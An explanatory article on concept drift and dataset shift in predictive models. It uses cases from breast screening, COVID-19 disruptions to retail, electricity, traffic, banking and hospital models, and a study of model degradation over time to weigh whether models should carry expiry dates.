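# Concept drift and expiry dates for predictive models

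## What a predictive model assumes and which changes break it

A predictive model is a rule that estimates an unknown outcome from the known features of a case. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, courier firms to estimate when a parcel will arrive, and hospitals to estimate which patients will fall seriously ill. Analysts fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes, and their employers then apply it to new cases for months or years. Meanwhile prices rise, treatments improve and customers move away, but the rule stays the same. Concept drift usually means a change over time in how the outcome depends on the features, though many writers use the term for any change in the data. An expiry date for a model would be a date, set in advance, by which its users must retest it on recent data, replace it or stop using it. Whether that is a good idea depends largely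 on which changes make the model's estimates worse and how quickly those changes happen.

### Fitting, testing and the assumption behind the score

A courier firm that wants to predict which parcels will arrive late might start with records of 100,000 past deliveries. Each record contains the delivery's features, x (distance, hour of dispatch, weather), and its outcome, y, which is 1 if the parcel was late and 0 if it was on time. The analysts choose a family of rules, such as a weighted sum of the features that a fixed curve converts into a probability. They also choose a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the prediction and the outcome. A computer then searches for the weights that minimize the average loss over the records. A flexible rule can fit chance quirks of the records as well as lasting patterns, so the analysts fit the model on four fifths of the deliveries and score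 it on the rest.

The test score carries over to new deliveries only if they come from the same joint distribution P(x,y) as the old ones. This distribution assigns a probability to every combination of features and outcome. Shuffling the records before splitting them ensures that the test set meets this condition, but nothing ensures that next year's deliveries will.

In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture for an MIT course on machine learning in healthcare, Kellis describes an analyst who has data from a population P and wants the rule with the smallest expected loss in another population Q, which may be a different hospital or simply the future. Kellis calls this problem "not well-posed" without further assumptions or information about Q. In the worst case, every outcome in Q is the reverse of what it would have been in P, so a model that was more accurate in P does worse in Q. Nobody expects this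 to happen, but no amount of data from P can rule it out. Anyone who claims that a model will keep working is therefore assuming that some part of P(x,y) will stay the same.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The parts come from two ways of splitting the joint distribution, which *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that estimate what students know, writes side by side:

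P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(x) is the mix of cases, and P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome for a case with given features. P(y) is how common the outcome is overall, and P(x|y) is the mix of features among cases with a given outcome. Any difference in the joint distribution P(x,y) between training and use is a distribution shift.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. If the courier firm wins contracts in the countryside, long trips become common, but a thirty-kilometre trip on a wet Friday is as likely to be late as before. Kellis gives a theorem that, with unlimited training data, a model can do as well in the new population as any model could, provided that P(y|x) is unchanged and every kind of case in the new population had some chance of appearing in the old one. But firms have limited data, and they may have almost none on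 thirty-kilometre trips. They also use simple models. If the true relation is a curve and the model is a straight line, the best line depends on where most of the cases lie, so a line that suits short trips can be very inaccurate on long ones.

A covariate shift can cause problems even when a model's predictions remain accurate. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by a working group convened by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, makes this point. If a clinic treats everyone above a fixed predicted risk, a change in its patients changes how many people it treats, even though the model is the same.

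In label shift, the frequency of the outcome P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The standard example is an illness that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times, as *Drift Happens* (2026) notes. For example, after the city closes a bridge, the same trip at the same hour in the same weather is late more often. Sometimes the cause is a real improvement, such as a new treatment that saves patients who would have died before, and sometimes people redefine the outcome. D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from an online textbook on deep learning, gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles and what is considered fashionable. Concept drift is generally the hardest of these shifts to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what the analysts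 set out to estimate.

### What a change in prevalence does to a test

Label shift has a larger effect than most people expect. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of patients who are ill (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of those who are healthy (its specificity). A clinic introduces the test when 10% of its patients have the illness, and that share later falls to 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
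|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of the ill) | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The test still detects the same share of ill people and clears the same share of healthy people, but a doctor who had learned that about half of alarms are false should now expect six out of seven to be false. Overall accuracy, in the bottom row, has risen slightly.

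The definitions overlap, because label shift always changes P(y|x) too. In the example, the probability of illness for a patient with an alarm dropped from 47% to 14%. Bayes' rule determines the size of this change once the new prevalence is known. An alarm multiplies the odds of illness by 0.80/0.10, or 8, so odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9 (47%), and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49 (14%). The same arithmetic can correct every prediction. It makes sense to keep the term concept drift for changes in P(y|x) that no such correction would undo.

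### Discrimination and calibration

The shifts affect a model's discrimination and calibration differently. Discrimination is how well the model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that had the outcome than to a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, one in ten should have the outcome.

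Calibration can fail without any change in ranking. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking the same but makes every probability too low by a factor of two. Ranking performance can also fall while calibration holds. For example, a hospital has equal numbers of two kinds of patient, with true risks of 10% and 50%, and a model that predicts exactly those risks. The model's AUROC is 0.74. If the hospital starts to take mostly referrals and 90% of its patients are now high-risk, every prediction is still right, but the AUROC drops to 0.57 because most pairs of patients have the same risk.

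*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) derives a general rule behind this from the direction of cause and effect. For features x and outcome y, discrimination depends on P(x|y) and calibration on P(y|x). A prognosis usually runs from causes to effects, for example from age and cholesterol to a future heart attack. When the mix of patients changes, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not, so a well-calibrated model stays calibrated while its discrimination changes. A diagnosis runs from effects to causes, for example from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram to the heart attack causing them. In that case, a change in patients alters P(y) but not P(x|y), so the model keeps its discrimination but loses its calibration. A lower AUROC in a new hospital is therefore no great cause for alarm for a prognostic model, but a marked change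 in calibration is.

The rule assumes that the mechanism linking cause to effect has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. It also gives no guarantee when features and outcome share a hidden cause. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so if the number of smokers changes, either property may change. Van Amsterdam tested the rule on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, discrimination varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak evidence.

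In published reports on clinical models, calibration deteriorates over time more often than discrimination. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, found 15 studies that tried to protect a clinical model against changes over time. Calibration deteriorated in all 11 studies that checked it. Discrimination deteriorated in three of the 12 that checked it, and all three used data from the same medical centre. The review included only studies that attempted a repair, so these are not typical models, and the studies shared no threshold for what counts as deterioration. Still, the most commonly reported cause was a change in how often the outcome occurred, which in a diagnostic model harms calibration but leaves the ranking intact.

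### Why falling accuracy does not identify the cause

If staff at the hospital with two kinds of patient treat a predicted risk of 50% or more as a forecast that the outcome will occur, the forecast is right for 90% of low-risk patients and half of high-risk ones. With equal numbers of each kind, it is right 70% of the time overall. After the switch to referrals, this falls to 54%, even though the model is as good as before for any individual patient.

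Now suppose the mix had stayed even, but the true risk of the low-risk patients had risen from 10% to 42%. Accuracy would again fall from 70% to 54%, but this time the model would be badly wrong about half the patients and would need fixing. The overall frequency of the outcome does not distinguish the two cases either, since it rises from 30% to 46% in both. Counting how many patients of each kind the hospital admits would distinguish them, but that requires data on the features as well as on the errors.

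Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, all depend on the frequency of the outcome. Label shift can therefore trigger a warning based on any of these measures even when the model has not degraded. Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring sensitivity and specificity, which a pure label shift does not change. Covariate shift can still change both, however. In the hospital example, the switch to referrals raises sensitivity from 83% to 98% and cuts specificity from 64% to 17%, although every prediction is still correct.

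In practice, the shifts also occur together. Rotalinti and colleagues, who likewise warn that performance measures cannot single out concept drift, give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Once doctors act on its warnings, early treatment alters the patients' physiology, the doctors order different tests, and the link between the recorded features and the outcome changes too. Rotalinti and colleagues regard working out how much each change contributes to a loss in performance as an open problem.

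### A scanner update that tripled the recall rate

A case from breast screening shows that a shift can have a small cause and that real events can be hard to fit to the definitions. Researchers ran a commercial AI system over the records of a regional screening programme in Scotland, covering 55,916 screening visits between 2016 and 2019. The system gives each set of mammograms a score between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold means that the woman should come back for further examination, which is called a "recall".

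Partway through the period, technicians upgraded the software on four of the five mammography machines, at different times. After each upgrade the AI's recall rate jumped, from a range of about 8% to 13% a month under the old software to 24% to 39% under the new, although the AI system had not changed. The upgrade is a convincing cause because the dates were staggered and the human radiologists who read the images first had a similar monthly recall rate before (about 4% to 7%) and after (3% to 8%). The vendor had to set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. The evaluation was retrospective, so no woman underwent needless tests because of the jump, but in live use the clinic would have had three times as many women to call back.

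Rotalinti and colleagues class the case as covariate drift, their name for any change in P(x), and the images did change. But strict covariate shift also requires P(y|x) to stay the same, which is doubtful here. If a score of 0.3 had still corresponded to the same probability of cancer, three times as many women above the threshold would have implied many more cancers, and there is no sign of such a rise among women in north-east Scotland. The case better fits what Kellis calls domain shift, because the breast tissue is the same but the instrument that turns it into features has changed. Kellis also gives the example of the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, after which hospital records listed the same illness under different codes.

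Newer work makes it unlikely that the Scottish case was a fluke. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a different commercial system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With one threshold for all three, the system flagged 23.5% of the images from the Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from the Philips machine, where it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. With a separate threshold for the Philips machine, it still missed 8. The vendor said that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The numbers of cancers are small, but a clinic that replaced one make with another and kept the same threshold could have a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a distribution shift forced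 researchers to reset the threshold of Google's mammography system in a trial at 12 sites.

### One term, several meanings

Researchers use the term "concept drift" in contradictory ways. In the artificial-intelligence research of the 1980s, a concept was a category that a program inferred from examples. Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger used "concept drift" in the title of a 1986 conference paper about categories whose definitions change over time. In statistics, Hidetoshi Shimodaira wrote in 2000 about "covariate shift", the problem of fitting a model to one mix of cases and using it on another, and the two fields' vocabularies have never fully merged.

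Researchers who study data streams, where cases arrive continuously, often take "concept" to mean the whole joint distribution. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), for example, defines concept drift as any change in P(x,y). *CaDrift* (2026) follows a much-cited 2014 survey in dividing concept drift into "real" drift, where P(y|x) changes, and "virtual" drift, which is covariate shift. It also calls real drift "distributional shift", although elsewhere that term covers all kinds of shift.

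The MHRA working group uses "drift" as the umbrella term, calls changes in P(x) and P(y) "data drift", and calls concept drift "model drift" because, in its view, concept drift reflects a change in the model's decision logic or definitions. "Model drift" is a poor name, because P(y|x) describes patients, and concept drift is a problem because that relationship can change while the model stays the same. The group also lists a deliberate change of the alarm threshold as a cause of concept drift, although moving a threshold doesn't affect who falls ill. When a vendor or a regulator reports "drift", it makes sense to ask which distribution changed.

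### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. A sudden change replaces one distribution with another at once, as the scanner upgrade did. Specialists distinguish two kinds of slow change. In gradual drift, old and new conditions exist side by side and the new ones take over, as when the wards of a hospital move one by one to a new record system. In incremental drift, a single set of conditions slowly changes, as when inflation makes a salary of £30,000 worth a little less every month. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that an abrupt drift takes days or weeks and a gradual one perhaps five to ten years.

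Recurring change brings old conditions back. Shopping before Christmas is more like shopping the previous December than shopping in October, so a shop that finds its December model useless in March may want it again the following December.

An owner who knows that a model loses a little accuracy each year can set an expiry date before the loss becomes serious, and can plan for seasonal changes in much the same way. Sudden changes are harder to plan for because they don't follow a schedule. When the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted shopping, travel and hospital care within weeks in March 2020, an expiry date two years away would not have protected a model from those changes.

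## How COVID-19 made existing models unreliable

The lockdowns of spring 2020 are the nearest thing to an experiment on sudden drift, because they affected so many predictive models at once. The evidence is much better in some industries than in others. Electricity companies learn the true demand soon after each forecast, so they could measure how wrong their models had become. Retailers and banks mostly described their difficulties to journalists and regulators without giving error rates.

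### Shops and fraud checks

A retailer's demand model estimates how many units of a product customers will buy in the coming weeks, using features such as past sales, price and season. In late February 2020, customers abruptly changed what they bought. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an MIT Technology Review article, describes the effect on the algorithms that firms use to manage stock, sell advertisements and screen for fraud. Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego normally top the searches on Amazon. Heaven reports that products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten in several countries in less than a week, and that by mid-April the American list consisted entirely of items like toilet paper, hand sanitizer and masks.

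Demand models suffered concept drift because the same product at the same price in the same season now sold in very different quantities. Fraud models had a similar problem. They score a payment partly by how unusual it is, and a surge in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies used to be a reason for an alert. During lockdown, such purchases were normal for people stuck at home. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to banks and insurers, had to change its models to allow for this.

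Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, told Heaven that "automation is in tailspin", while others said their systems were just about working with some manual correction. Pactera Edge sells help with such systems, so its view probably deserves less weight.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, which draws on interviews with heads of analytics departments, reports that many firms put their demand models on hold and used moving averages, or simply looked at what they had shipped the day before. One manager said the automated models had not coped well with "eight weeks of zeros". Zero sales can mean that a shop was shut or that nobody wanted the product, and a model with no feature for closures will forecast low demand in either case.

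Other firms kept their models running but watched them more closely. Hanesbrands, a clothing manufacturer with over 100,000 demand models, began producing its outlier reports weekly or more often instead of monthly. Analysts at one consumer-goods company turned to models they had built for hurricanes. None of the managers gave an error rate, but their switch to moving averages suggests that they trusted a simple rule based on recent data more than an elaborate one based on old data.

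### Electricity demand under lockdown

Grid operators can store little power, so suppliers forecast demand a day or more ahead to decide which power stations to run. EDF, the main French supplier, forecasts demand with a generalized additive model, which adds up separate curves for the effects of variables such as temperature and time of year. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) fits such a model to French demand from January 2012 to August 2019, with one version for each half-hour of the day. The features also include the day of the week and the demand one day and one week earlier.

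Obst and colleagues, who work at EDF, measured the average percentage error, the gap between forecast and actual demand as a share of actual demand. It was 1.39% from September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, and 3.12% from mid-April to early June. The typical error grew by about 1,900 megawatts in the first month of lockdown, more than any single French nuclear reactor produces. EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. The errors would probably have been slightly larger in every period in live use, because the researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

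The forecasts were too high because offices and shops had closed and weekday demand had come to look like Saturday demand. A Tuesday in late March needed less electricity than an equally cold Tuesday a year earlier, which is an example of concept drift. Including the previous day's demand as a feature did not correct the forecasts within a day or two, because the weights came from normal weeks, when demand climbs much more steeply from Sunday to Monday than it did under lockdown. Treating every day as a Saturday made the forecasts too low, with an error of 6.09% in the first month and 8.40% after that.

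A version that re-estimates its weights after each new outcome did better. Without intervention, its error was 3.66% in the first month. When the researchers set it to allow for a large break on 16 March, the error fell to 2.73%, and from mid-April it was 1.62%, close to normal. However, they did this in hindsight, and the method requires someone to know that a break has happened and supply its date.

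Obst and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts for the first days of lockdown, when there was no lockdown data to adapt to. Italy had locked down a week before France, so they corrected the French model by the change in Italian demand. This cut the typical error on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and by the second period the corrected model's error was about twice that of the uncorrected one. De Vilmarest and Goude later used adaptive models to win a contest to forecast demand through this unstable period, as they describe in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021).

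*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports a similar test of three common kinds of model that forecast New York City's hourly demand a day ahead.

| Average percentage error | 1 January to 21 March 2020 | 21 March to 30 June 2020 | Lockdown, after updating on new data | Lockdown, with mobility data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.10% | 8.63% | 8.73% | 5.25% |
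| Random forest | 2.84% | 8.20% | 8.20% | 6.15% |
| Support vector machine | 4.54% | 10.79% | 10.69% | 6.84% |

The errors more than doubled for all three models, and updating the models on the new observations made almost no difference. A correction based on how much people were moving around cut the errors by 25% to 39%.

This result also shows that whether a change counts as concept drift depends on which features the analysts recorded. Without mobility data, demand was lower than before for the same weekday and weather, so P(y|x) had changed. Adding mobility as a feature moves some of this change into P(x), because people stayed at home on many more days than before. Only part of the change moves, since the errors stayed well above their old level even with mobility included.

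The size of the problem varied by region. According to the same source, peak demand in April was about 10% below its expected level in New York and the Midwest but only 3% below in Texas. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that day-ahead forecasts got worse in New York and Florida, while California's mean error was considerably smaller than in 2019. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that mean, California's figure is weaker evidence of good forecasts than it looks.

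Some models made their worst errors weeks after restrictions began. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) covers three models over the ten weeks after a stay-at-home order. Their errors were around 3% before the order. Afterwards the average error stayed tolerable, but daily errors swung widely and peaked above 10% between the 40th and 60th days, too late for a check at two weeks to catch.

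The drop in electricity demand was also temporary. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) puts the drop during lockdowns at 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, and French demand returned almost to its earlier level once the restrictions ended. A model thoroughly refitted to lockdown conditions would therefore have been wrong again, this time by predicting too little demand.

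### Traffic

Google Maps estimates trip times from live traffic and records of how fast cars usually move on each road at each hour. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) gives the example of a Californian freeway where cars typically travel at 65 miles per hour early in the morning and at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. When lockdowns started, worldwide traffic fell by up to 50%. Presumably many late-afternoon jams disappeared, so the same road at the same hour now had a different typical speed, which is concept drift.

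In response, Google changed its models to automatically prioritize traffic patterns from the last two to four weeks over older ones, according to Lau, a product manager at the company. Lau writes that predictions have been accurate for over 97% of trips, but does not define "accurate" or give separate figures for the pandemic.

The live data probably limited the harm, because current speeds on a road are a good guide to the next ten minutes even when historical patterns have changed. The old records matter more for the later part of a long drive. Google's remedy limits the age of the data, not the age of the model. A system that mostly uses the last four weeks also has little relevant data for predicting traffic on a holiday weekend.

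### Banks' forecasts of their own losses

Value-at-risk is a bank's estimate of the daily loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. American banks compare this estimate with each day's result over the previous 250 trading days and count each larger loss as a breach. A correct model should have two or three breaches a year.

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a US Federal Reserve note by Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), reports 57 value-at-risk (VAR) breaches at nine systemically important banks in the first quarter of 2020, or 6.3 per bank. A correct model would have had about 0.6 per bank over the quarter's 62 trading days. *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, a Risk.net article, gives a lower total for a slightly different group of eight banks, with eight breaches at Wells Fargo and none at BNY Mellon.

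To penalize bad models, the rules require a bank to hold more capital if it has many breaches. Its value-at-risk figures are multiplied by a factor that rises from 3 for a bank with four or fewer breaches to 4 for a bank with ten or more. In March 2020 many banks were about to face higher factors at once, and regulators feared that they would lend less in the middle of a crash. The regulators froze the factors at their end-of-2019 values until 30 September 2020, which reduced the capital the banks had to hold by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total for market risk. They later excluded all breaches between 6 and 27 March from the count. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) allowed firms to offset the effect of new breaches by reducing another capital requirement.

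The regulators' justification was that the markets had been extraordinary and the models were not at fault. Abboud and colleagues tested this by building some simple models and applying them to a portfolio of equal parts US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Historical simulation, which ranks the past year's daily returns and uses the loss near the bottom, had nine breaches in the quarter. GARCH reacts faster because it estimates tomorrow's volatility from recent volatility and the size of the latest surprise. It had six breaches when refitted daily, nine when its weights were left as they had been in 2019, and eleven when its data was also a week old.

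So the banks, whose portfolios were much more complicated, did about as well as the best of these benchmarks. Abboud and colleagues also found that the weight on the latest surprise rose from 0.29 to 0.39 over March, which suggests that shocks carried over more strongly from one day to the next. That would be concept drift in the strict sense, but the standard errors are large enough that the rise could be chance.

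Probably no ordinary model would have passed in March 2020, but the banks' models also had flaws of their own. As Abboud and colleagues acknowledge, banks have a reason to set value-at-risk on the high side, and this caution may have kept the number of breaches down. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), which uses data from individual trading desks, reports that breaches in the past ten business days predicted further breaches, especially during the crisis. With a good model, a breach should not help predict later ones, because the estimate would already have gone up. The pattern suggests that many desks were slow to feed new data into their models.

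During the days of the breaches, the largest banks earned more from new trades than they lost on their existing positions. A backtest excludes new trades because it assumes that the bank holds yesterday's portfolio unchanged, so it can record a breach even when the bank makes money overall.

### Lending and other banking models

The only evidence on models outside the trading desk is a survey from August 2020, in which the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* that about 35% of the banks said their models performed worse. They think the likely reason is that unemployment and mortgage forbearance (agreements that let borrowers postpone payments) rose so much that banks had to recalibrate their models. Forbearance is especially awkward for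 a credit model because a borrower who has permission to skip payments is not recorded as being in arrears, so the recorded outcome no longer means what it used to.

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes a sample of 26 banks with around 88% of UK bank assets, so the 35% corresponds to about nine banks. Respondents could only classify an effect as small or large, and they were describing their own models to their own supervisor. The survey therefore establishes that the problem was fairly common but provides little information about its size.

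Some American lenders dealt with their uncertainty by tightening the rules they applied alongside their models. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, raised the minimum credit score for new mortgages to 700 and the minimum down payment to 20%. An executive at another company told MIT Sloan Management Review that the company still modelled its customers as it had before the pandemic, then added an extra risk factor. Such measures protect the lender but disadvantage applicants who would have repaid.

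Robitzki's *Fried Circuits* mentions a firm whose investment recommendations relied on the tone of news stories. In spring 2020 nearly all news was gloomy, so tone was little help in choosing between companies.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, also bought houses at prices based on an algorithm's estimate of their value and resold them some months later. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business. According to VentureBeat, a "misfiring algorithm" overvalued the houses Zillow bought in late 2021 by more than $500 million. Writers on model drift often cite the case as a warning.

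People disagree about how much of the loss was the algorithm's fault. The total cannot settle the question because it also depends on managers, who decide how close to the algorithm's estimate to bid and how many houses to buy. For example, a 5% overestimate on 25,000 houses worth $400,000 each comes to $500 million. An error of 5% is unremarkable when predicting a house price several months ahead, but buying 25,000 houses based on such predictions would be a business decision.

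Zillow could have overpaid for houses even without drift. Owners know about problems, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, that are missing from the model's data, so they are more likely to accept an offer above the house's true value than one below it. The company will therefore overpay on average for the houses it buys, even if the model's errors average out to zero over all houses. Drift may have made this worse, because house prices had been rising unusually fast during the pandemic and a model fitted to those months could project the rise too far. The label delay, the time until the true outcome is known, was also long, because Zillow learned what a house was worth only when it sold the house. By then it had bought many more.

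### Emergency departments

In spring 2020, patients with a new disease, COVID-19, arrived at hospitals, while many people with other conditions stayed away. This simultaneously changed the mix of cases, the frequency of outcomes and probably the relation between the two.

In *Emergency department admissions during COVID-19*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on pre-pandemic data to estimate which emergency department patients would need a hospital bed. Its AUROC was 0.856 (confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) for visits before the pandemic and 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837) for visits during it. This means that, when comparing a patient who needed a bed with one who did not, the model ranked them in the wrong order 17.4% of the time during the pandemic, up from 14.4%. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so the drop is probably not due to chance, but a hospital could reasonably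 have kept using the model.

A change in the mix of patients can lower the AUROC by itself, so the drop may not mean that the model's predictions had become wrong for any particular kind of patient. People with trivial injuries, who are easy to rank, may have stayed at home.

In April 2020, a model that warned staff of sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital began to produce spurious alerts, and the hospital had to deactivate it. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) recounts the incident from a letter by Finlayson and colleagues. Ji and colleagues attribute the problem to changes in patient demographics, which would make it covariate shift. Concept drift probably contributed too. Before 2020, a patient with fever and laboured breathing had a fair chance of having a bacterial infection that could turn into sepsis, whereas in April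 2020 the same signs often meant COVID-19.

This may also explain why the admission model performed so much better under the same shock. Someone who is old and very short of breath needs a hospital bed whatever the cause, so the features that predict admission kept much of their predictive value. A sepsis model has the narrower task of distinguishing one kind of serious illness from others, and the pandemic brought in many patients whose illness resembled sepsis.

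Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, list temporary deactivation and retraining among the remedies for "black swan" events. Their example, from before COVID-19, is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the number of flu cases in the United States. It relied too much on the normal winter pattern and completely missed the out-of-season H1N1 pandemic. When the Michigan doctors switched their model off, they lost a warning system for a deadly condition, although a system that raises false alarms in an overcrowded hospital may be worse than none.

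### Which models held up, and whether a date would have helped

Few of the models with published figures failed completely. Errors in electricity forecasts grew by a factor of two to four, and the admission model became slightly worse at ranking patients. The models that did best had features that kept their meaning, or gave very recent outcomes a lot of weight. Recent data was not enough on its own, as the New York models show, and the French method worked much better when someone supplied the lockdown's start date.

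An expiry date probably wouldn't have prevented much of this. The French demand model's training data ended in August 2019, so with an expiry date one year later, it would have run through the entire first lockdown. With a strict limit of six months, its owners would have had to retest it at the end of February 2020. They would have used data from the autumn and winter, when its error was about 1.4%, and approved it just over two weeks before it failed.

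The first French lockdown lasted 55 days, so a yearly expiry date set without knowledge of the pandemic had a 15% chance of falling within it. Monthly retests would have caught the problem on average about two weeks after it started, but by then EDF's experts were already correcting the forecasts by hand. The value-at-risk models are an even harder case for expiry dates. Abboud and colleagues refitted their benchmark every day, which amounts to an expiry date of one day, and it still had six breaches, ten times as many as it should have had.

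Most firms also did not need an expiry date to know that something was wrong, as Michael Berthold, head of the software company KNIME, points out in TechTarget's *Ensuring predictive model accuracy in the age of COVID-19*. An abrupt change, which he calls a "concept jump", shows up in the data within minutes or hours, whereas gradual drift can be mistaken for random error. In his view, the data alone cannot identify the event behind the jump, so people need to know what is going on in the world. EDF's experts and the staff in Michigan had that knowledge and acted on it.

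An expiry date might have been more useful for the emergency fixes. Google's two-to-four-week weighting, the lenders' extra risk factors and any model refitted to lockdown demand all suited temporary conditions, and firms can easily forget to remove such changes after a crisis. US regulators did set an end date of 30 September 2020 for one of their own measures, the freeze on the capital multipliers.

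## How fast models lose accuracy in ordinary times

An expiry date makes most sense for a model that loses accuracy slowly and at a fairly steady rate. Researchers study how common this is by training models on old data and testing them on later years, preferably years without dramatic events. Some models lost almost no accuracy over several years. At the other extreme, a risk score for heart surgery eventually predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

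### A simulation with 128 models

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets. The datasets cover flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 large companies, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. The models were ridge regression, a weighted sum of the features with a penalty that keeps the weights small; a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors; and a neural network.

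For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date t, trained the model on the year of data before it, and measured its mean squared error (MSE) on test cases from that time. Then they tested the same model on data from d days later, where d was a random number of days up to half the length of the dataset. The relative error at age d is

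E(d) = MSE(t + d) / MSE(t)

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new, and a value of 2 means its mean squared error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. In some, the error grew gradually, at most linearly, and occasionally shrank again. In a few, it hardly changed. One clinic model and one weather model had almost the same error for several years, although the clinic data had serious outliers and a downward trend.

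Other models failed abruptly after a long period of good performance. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a ridge regression model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Anyone judging the neural network by its first year would have expected it to stay accurate too.

In a third group, the median error stayed fairly low, but the gap between the best and worst quarters of the deployments widened. Each simulated deployment started on a different date, so a wide gap means that two models of the same age can have very different errors depending on when they were trained.

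### What the 91% counts

The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse, and it doesn't measure how much worse they got. Vela and colleagues give no threshold for degradation, so a pair whose error rose by 5% may count the same as one whose error tripled. In a separate analysis of two datasets, they call a model accurate if its relative error is below 2, and the share of accurate models falls with age. Suppose a model explains 80% of the variation in waiting times. If its mean squared error doubles while waiting times vary as much as before, it explains 60%, which is a serious loss but one that some users could tolerate.

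Vela and colleagues left out data with abrupt changes in the outcome, which should make the decay look milder than in practice. They also kept only pairs in which the model explained 70% to 90% of the variation when it was new. This has the opposite effect, because relative error can grow more when a model starts out accurate. When a model becomes no better than guessing the average, its relative error is 10 if it originally explained 90% of the variation, but only 1.1 if it explained 10%. The 128 pairs are also less varied than they seem, because 26 of the 32 datasets are airports or shares. The same storms and airlines affect many airports, and share prices tend to rise and fall together.

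A more basic problem is that the relative error compares two different periods, and the later one may be harder to predict. If a share price doubles and the model keeps missing it by 1%, the squared error in dollars quadruples. Vela and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Rising prices are also a particular problem for a random forest, which predicts averages of past outcomes and so can never predict a price above the highest one in its training year. This may explain some of the failures in data that grew slowly and predictably.

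Ji and colleagues tested how much the choice of comparison matters, using health-insurance claims from about 1.6 million patients. When they compared each one-year-old model's score with its own score a year earlier, they flagged 72 prediction tasks as affected by a shift. When they compared it with the score of a freshly trained model on the same new data, they flagged 98. Only 37 tasks were on both lists. For example, a 2017 model that predicted abnormal results on a blood-clotting test did worse in 2018, but retraining would not have helped, because a new model trained on 2018 data also did worse.

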